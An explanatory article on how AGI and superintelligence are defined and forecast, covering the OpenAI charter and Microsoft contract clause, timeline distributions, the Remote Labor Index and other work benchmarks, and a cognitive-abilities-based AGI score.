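# Definitions of AGI and Superintelligence, and Forecasts of When They Will Arrive

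## What AGI, superintelligence and a timeline forecast are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one or both. A forecast of when either will arrive is called a timeline. People often define these terms differently, so forecasts that look comparable may be about different events.

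People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one kind of problem. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. A narrow system does its own task well but cannot apply what it has learned to another. How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Google DeepMind's grading scheme places AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, near the top of the human range but still classes it as narrow, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They object to classing systems only as narrow or general, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026) they use five grades of generality instead. In their view, the useful question about a chatbot that can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem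 is how general it is.

### Where the terms came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated weapons production would start an arms race too fast for diplomacy, and he needed a name for the kind of AI that could make such automation possible. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane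 or planning a battle. He argued that people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) and journalist Jeremy Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) both quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which broadens it from factories and armies to work in general.

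Few people read Gubrud's paper, and the term came into use independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. The researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel disliked that phrase because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the people who built existing systems. But Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the episode to 2001, and Peter Voss, another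 AI researcher, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together.

The book's own definition has little in common with Gubrud's, which was based on whether a machine could take over a person's job. Goertzel and Pennachin required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Their definition is also vaguer. Kahn points out that it leaves open how much self-understanding is "reasonable" and which complex problems count.

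The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly as a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing serious work from those supposedly wasting their time on small problems. Work on many of those problems later helped the field advance.

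Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but people also disagree about how much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard. Kahn describes it as AI smarter than all humans combined, a far higher bar. He adds that most researchers treat AGI and superintelligence as separate milestones, while public discussion does not distinguish them. Gubrud gave an early reason to expect a small gap between the two. A machine with only human intelligence would never tire, would have direct access to databases and fast processors, and could be copied without first spending twenty years in education.

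### Three choices inside every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count, which humans to compare the machine with, and whether to judge it by what it can do, what it costs or what people use it for.

The set of tasks that an AGI is expected to perform has shrunk over the decades. Scientific American recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions then dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to mental tasks in general and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News'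 *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to most of the *economically valuable* tasks that a person can do at a computer; OpenAI's charter also refers to economically valuable work. Each narrower definition is easier to meet, even if the machines don't improve. A forecaster who still uses Minsky's list must predict progress in robotics as well as software.

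The choice of humans matters as much. Legg has described AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things "people can typically do", and Kahn asks which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and they distinguish a system that beats the median of that sample on every mental faculty from one that reaches its 99th percentile. DeepMind's earlier grading scheme compares machines with *skilled* adults, at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and finally above everyone. Counting only skilled adults can raise the standard a lot. The median adult cannot translate a Portuguese contract at all, so almost any translation program does better, but the median skilled adult at that task is a working translator. No human has ever met the standard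 of matching the best expert in every field, since nobody is the best translator, surgeon and tax lawyer at once.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether. It argues that there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed budget of time and resources for the comparison. It also argues that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural conditions, so matching it would not amount to generality. This is a good argument against treating "human-level" as a mathematical property, but it has less force against a standard that people simply stipulate. Burnell and colleagues can name their sample, tasks and conditions, and anyone can then check a system against them, whether or not the result deserves the word "general".

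Definitions also differ in whether they test ability or cost. Some require only that a machine can do a task, while others require that it do the task for less than a person charges. When OpenAI's o3 model made large gains on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people typically grasp in seconds, it cost about $30 a puzzle in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. At $3,000 a puzzle, o3 passes the test of ability but fails the test of cost. Speed matters too. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. They also warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it is meant to do.

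A third kind of definition is based on how AI is used or what effects it has. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or growth in the world economy of 10 per cent a year. It also describes the related idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Outsiders can check the results of such tests in accounts and statistics. But the results also depend on laws, customers and management, so a machine that could do everything might fail the tests for years.

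This last choice can shift a forecast by a decade, as an invented example shows. Ruth and Omar agree about everything that will happen. In 2029 a laboratory will demonstrate a system that does any computer-based job as well as a typical professional, at ten times the professional's wage. By 2033 the price will have fallen below the wage. By 2039, once insurers, courts and managers have adapted, such systems will be doing most office work. When a journalist asks when AGI will arrive, Ruth, who defines it by ability, says 2029, and Omar, who defines it by use, says 2039. The journalist reports that experts are ten years apart, but no evidence about computer chips or algorithms could narrow the gap, because Ruth and Omar already agree about both.

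### How to read a timeline

A single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, even when the event is well defined. A proper timeline is a probability distribution over all the dates on which the event might happen, plus the possibility that it never does. The most convenient form is cumulative. If *T* is the unknown date of arrival, the forecaster gives, for each date *t*, the probability *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*) that the event will have happened by then. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

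| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2031 | 50% |
| 2040 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent, which here is the end of 2031. This forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. The 80 per cent interval leaves out 10 per cent of the probability at each end, so it runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060. The last 10 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Forecasters rarely quote an average because "never" has no date to include in the calculation.

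The most likely single year can differ from the median. In the table, 2028 has a probability of 15%, more than any other year, but the median falls three years later. Forecasts of technology often have this lopsided shape, because an event can come only so soon but may be delayed almost indefinitely. Readers have confused the two measures in practice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later.

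Some of the same people have since published a forecast that includes most of these parts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two defined events. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. This replaces a forecast from less than three months earlier, when Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected SAR soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

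The SAR forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and a probability with that condition can be much higher than one without it. For example, a forecaster might give SAR in 2027 a 60 per cent chance if nobody slows down and 10 per cent if somebody does, and think a slowdown 25 per cent likely. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5 per cent, so the same view of the technology makes SAR in 2027 likely if nobody slows down but slightly unlikely overall. The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause, and would be glad if a pause made their dates wrong.

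Verbal summaries can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. In his response, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". One side calls it likely and the other unlikely, but their estimates may be only ten or twenty percentage points apart. Mowshowitz also lists the events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the first effects in the physical world, the moment when humans are out of the loop in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. Readers can infer little about the timing of the other events from a date for one of them unless the forecaster also explains how much time separates them.

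### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also helped to settle famous problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical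 rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Results on ordinary professional work are uneven, and the same model may match a specialist on one assignment and produce work that no employer would accept on the next. Researchers call this profile "jagged". It makes comparisons with humans depend more on the choice of tasks and human standard than they would if machines improved evenly. Gubrud partly anticipated this in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

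## AGI defined by the work it can do

Economic definitions of AGI are based on which jobs a machine could do, regardless of how it thinks. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a well-known version, the employment test, in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* According to an extract published by the Foresight Institute, he wanted AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of vacancies, and included computer programmers, paralegals, financial examiners, dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. Humans do all of these jobs, but Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate them all. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level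 AI means?"

Testing an AI on many jobs guards against the mistake of treating a single feat as evidence of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that building a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. Computers overtook the best players in the 1990s but could do little else. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recounts this history and tentatively favours Nilsson's test. It suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. This is a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams, but an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself for each one.

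### The OpenAI charter, clause by clause

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter sets a threshold, while Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs done acceptably. OpenAI has also used looser wording. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

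The word "autonomous" excludes work that a person steers. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with a chatbot is still doing the job. "Highly" is vaguer. It could describe a system that needs a person to check the finished work, or one that needs a person only to set the goal.

Because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, it does not require one machine to do everything. A thousand narrow programs, each excellent at one job, could together meet its definition. MIRI considered such a bundle, which it called a "Kludge AI", and denied that it would have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. This distinction may not matter to someone who cares mainly about jobs and wages, since the effect on a paralegal, for example, is much the same either way.

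Strictly, an AI that only matches humans does not "outperform" them, but people often relax this requirement. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human", which counts ties and excludes physical work. The charter doesn't specify whether "better" refers to quality, speed or cost, or whether the humans are typical workers or the best in the trade.

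The phrase "economically valuable" limits the test to work that somebody would pay for. Much of its appeal is that anyone can look up a wage. But wages depend on scarcity and bargaining power as well as difficulty, and they leave out unpaid work such as raising one's own children.

That leaves "most". It presumably means more than half, but the charter gives no unit to count.

### One economy, several verdicts

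Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, and an AI system does 60 of them better than human workers, without help. Those 60 tasks account for 35 per cent of all wages, so on average they pay less than the others. The system can do every task in only 10 per cent of occupations. This share is much lower than 60 per cent because a single task the system can't do keeps it from doing the whole job. If each occupation combined five tasks picked at random, the chance that the system could do all five would be about 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. With four tasks it would be 13 per cent.

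| Reading of "most economically valuable work" | The system's share | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks, counting each one once | 60% | Yes |
| Most tasks, weighted by wages | 35% | No |
| Most occupations, done in full | 10% | No |
| Most computer-based work, weighted by wages (if that work earns half of all wages and includes all 60 tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| Most tasks, done better *and* more cheaply (if the machine costs more than a worker at 20 of the 60) | 40% | No |

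The system would also fall far short of two standards used in surveys of researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to be able to do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires them to be able to do every occupation.

Counting tasks is the weakest of these readings, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. If a statistician splits each of the 60 automated tasks in two and leaves the other 40 alone, the system's score rises from 60 per cent to 75 per cent (120 out of 160), although the system has not changed. Its score weighted by wages stays at 35 per cent. Weighting by wages also fits the words "economically valuable" better. But someone worried about unemployment may prefer to count whole occupations, since a worker whose job is half automated may keep it.

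### The clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft built this uncertain definition into a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Until October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide whether that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The companies had opposing interests in how strictly to read "most" in the definition, because a looser reading would let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights sooner.

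In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial condition in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to a requirement much like the charter's. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

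The threshold makes some sense as a commercial bargain because it protects the early investors' returns, but it is a poor measure of a system's ability. A mediocre system might earn $100 billion by selling advertising, and a brilliant one would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The accounts would not have settled every dispute either, because the reported condition was an *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would still have had to judge.

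In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI, would have the final say on any declaration of AGI. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration was now a much smaller risk to it. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

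Two months later the companies dropped the arrangement. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. The agreement now relies on calendar dates and a payment cap instead of a definition of AGI. The companies had reasons to renegotiate besides the definition, so its removal does not prove that it was unworkable. OpenAI, for example, gained the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider.

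### Transformative AI

The reported profit threshold defines AGI partly by its effects, whereas transformative AI is defined entirely by them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR attributes a more measurable standard, growth of 10 per cent a year, to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

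In the economy of 100 tasks, whether a system meets a growth standard depends heavily on how fast businesses adopt it. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of national income, that the machines cost almost nothing to run, and that displaced workers find equally productive work elsewhere. A rough estimate of the gain in output is then 0.35 × 0.60, or 21 per cent. If businesses adopt the system over two years, the economy grows by an extra 10 per cent a year, and the system meets Nadella's standard during those years. If adoption takes ten years, the extra growth is about 2 per cent a year, and the same system falls short of the standard.

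Transformative AI can also arrive without AGI. For example, a narrow program that discovered how to make very cheap energy might transform the world. People who study the consequences of AI may consider this an advantage of the definition, because they care about the upheaval whatever kind of machine causes it. But nobody can be sure a change is on the scale of the industrial revolution until much of it has happened, which is too late for a warning.

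Under METR's own working definition, which is again based on ability, a system is AGI if it can automate the vast majority of *non-physical* work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. This definition covers a narrower range of work than the charter's, but it requires a system to do a larger share of that work, and to a higher standard.

### How much paid work AI can do now

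*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes close to the charter's wording. The researchers bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240, including video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to finish the project. Human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4 per cent agreement among evaluators, using a majority vote of three.

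In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were elementary, such as truncated videos and corrupt files, and some agents drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, equivalent to about 99 projects, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

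Better models explain only part of the rise in scores. The first agents had a budget of $30 a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Including such help is fair, because a customer could use it too.

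Even 41.3 per cent is less than half, so the best public model does not yet do "most" of this sample. The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 design project equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore add up the price of the projects that an agent completes, and they calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set:

$$1-\frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{cheapest successful AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

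Suppose people charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent completes the first two for $10 each. Its automation rate is 67 per cent, but it has earned only 30 per cent of the money. The three projects now cost $720 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 28 per cent. On the real index the average price is $633, more than three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. An agent could complete most of the projects and still earn less than half of it.

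The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical labour, work that involves clients (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking). A score of 41.3 per cent on the remaining work is therefore far from showing that AI can do 41.3 per cent of the work in the economy.

Human judges are also still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, while people gave it 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI judges cannot do that reliably.

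OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval, uses smaller pieces of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy, and professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues noted that by late 2025 models were already close to human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. They thought this showed a large potential to help workers, but did not measure whether AI could complete whole projects. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a variant run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. These are Elo points, and a lead of 100 means winning about 64 per cent of direct comparisons. The scores rank models against each other but don't measure how often a model beats a professional,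 so they cannot show whether a model meets the charter's definition.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

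Models therefore look close to human on short tasks, pass fewer than half of the freelance projects and fall short of the standard expected of an employee on the job. Length does not seem to explain this, because success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. Agents finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but Fable 5 and its contemporaries could not transcribe music, which a professional does quickly. Hong's findings suggest that models' judgement about their own work is a larger part of the problem. However, one small organisation with high standards does not represent the whole economy, and a less demanding employer might already be satisfied.

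### Hard cases

Physical work is a problem for the charter because its wording plainly includes it. A system that could do all desk work but no physical work could meet the definition only if desk work made up more than half of the total value. METR avoids the problem by excluding physical work. Nilsson would not have accepted that, because humans also do physical jobs such as washing dishes and mending roofs. Defenders of the narrower definition can reply that software able to do nearly all desk work, including robotics research, might produce capable robots soon afterwards. But that is a forecast, and building it into the definition assumes the answer to a question that a timeline should leave open.

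Other work is valuable partly because a human does it. Spectators still follow human chess champions, although programs play better. Some clients would refuse a marriage counsellor who had never been hurt by anyone, however good the advice. If the product is a game between two people, no machine can supply it, so a definition that required *all* work would be impossible to meet. The defenders' best reply is that the charter requires only *most* work. They can also judge quality without knowing who did the work, as GDPval does, and treat a preference for humans as a fact about customers. This approach works well for a legal brief but badly for a funeral address, because the mourners care who is speaking.

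People may also keep jobs that machines do better. The Foresight Institute makes this point with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of scarce computing time produces $500 of value in drug research or $60 in bookkeeping, while a human bookkeeper produces $30. The machine is better at bookkeeping, but its owner will use it for research and keep the bookkeeper. An economy with plenty of human jobs could therefore already contain AGI in the charter's sense.

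The most awkward problem for the charter's definition is that automating tasks can reduce a system's share of economically valuable work. In the economy of 100 tasks, the automated 60 originally earn 35 per cent of all wages. Suppose that competition between AI companies then cuts the price of those tasks by 90 per cent, while the other 40 keep their price. The automated tasks are now worth 3.5 units out of 68.5, so the system's share has fallen from 35 per cent to about 5, although it can still do everything it could do before. If this happens each time a task is automated, the most valuable work will tend to be whatever machines cannot yet do, and AI could improve for decades without being able to do most economically valuable work.

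Nilsson saw part of this problem. He expected many of today's jobs to disappear, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did", so he changed his test from whether machines have automated jobs to whether they could. Defenders of the charter can go further and fix both the list of tasks and their prices as of a chosen year, as statisticians do to measure inflation. Mazeika and colleagues do this on a small scale by valuing every project at what the human professional charged.

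But a fixed list of tasks goes out of date. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work. Judged by the tasks and prices of 1800, tractors and harvesters would nearly qualify as AGI, falling short only because the definition requires autonomy and many of them still need drivers. A list from 2018, the year of OpenAI's charter, doesn't produce such an absurd result yet, but by 2050 it may include a lot of work that nobody wants done. OpenAI has never specified which year's tasks and prices it means.

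## AGI defined by the range of human mental abilities

Other researchers define AGI by the mental abilities a machine shares with people, regardless of what it can earn. A system that earned a fortune but forgot every conversation would not qualify. The most detailed definition of this kind comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025 with 32 co-authors. It requires a system to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the range of things a mind can do and how well it does them. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the definition.

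### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study these correlations with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could explain them. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines more than a century of this work into a three-layer hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version. The top layer is *g*, a single factor for general intelligence. The middle layer has 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and reasoning about new problems. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly.

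As early as 2014, *AI Evaluation* pointed out that the areas listed in any AI textbook, such as learning, perception and problem solving, correspond roughly to some of the CHC abilities. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that most of the debate about general intelligence in machines ignored the research on humans, which already had a definition of the term.

Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out the physical and sensory abilities on McGrew's list, such as smell, touch and bodily coordination, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also score the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, which McGrew's list treats as one ability. After a few other adjustments, ten abilities remain, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

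### How graders test the ten abilities

| Ability | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in school-leavers' exams in science and history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
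| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally; notice an impossible event in a video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; tell two rhythms apart | 0% | 6% |
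| Speed | React to a colour; draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower skills, often with a numerical pass mark. Science, for example, is worth two points. A system gets both if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile of test-takers. For induction, the graders use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the candidate completes a pattern of shapes. A system takes it twice, once with pictures and once with the same puzzles described in words. Each time, it gets one point for reaching the human median or two for reaching the 90th percentile, so induction is worth four points.

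Grading a system involves some judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of providing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. A high score on a public dataset usually isn't enough, because a company may have trained its model on similar questions, so graders should reword the questions and check whether the score drops. Two careful graders could still disagree by a few points. The examples are also all in English, and some are specific to the United States.

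A perfect score is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires multivariable calculus, competition algebra and a score in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, so a good lawyer who has forgotten calculus would fall just short. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, and that a college degree would not be enough.

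### A jagged profile

GPT-5's total was roughly double GPT-4's. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gain mainly to image and audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

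Both models stopped learning when their training ended, so each new session began from the same point. Developers work around this by putting a long record of earlier work into the context window, in effect substituting working memory for long-term memory. They also use search tools to make up for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. They expect the memory workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

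These scores are now out of date, and the project's page still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside an agentic harness (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps), but he does not calculate a score. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. This increase shows substantial progress, but it cannot be converted into points on the AGI score. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so further progress in that area, even proving the Riemann hypothesis, would not raise the score.

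Newer models still perform unevenly on other tests. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), collected results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but 59.3 per cent on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that imitates office workflows. A second article on the site, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that Astra invented its own notation to solve unfamiliar puzzles, then discarded it and could not build on it in the next task. If this account is right, Astra still has the weakness that left GPT-5 with zero out of ten points for memory storage.

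### What an average hides

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. To see how much this matters, let *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ be a system's scores on the ten abilities, each out of 100. Three ways of combining them are:

$$\text{arithmetic mean}=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_{10}}{10},\qquad \text{geometric mean}=(s_1\times\dots\times s_{10})^{1/10},\qquad \text{minimum}=\min(s_1,\dots,s_{10})$$

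| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on all ten abilities | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 on nine, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 on nine, 1 on memory storage | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
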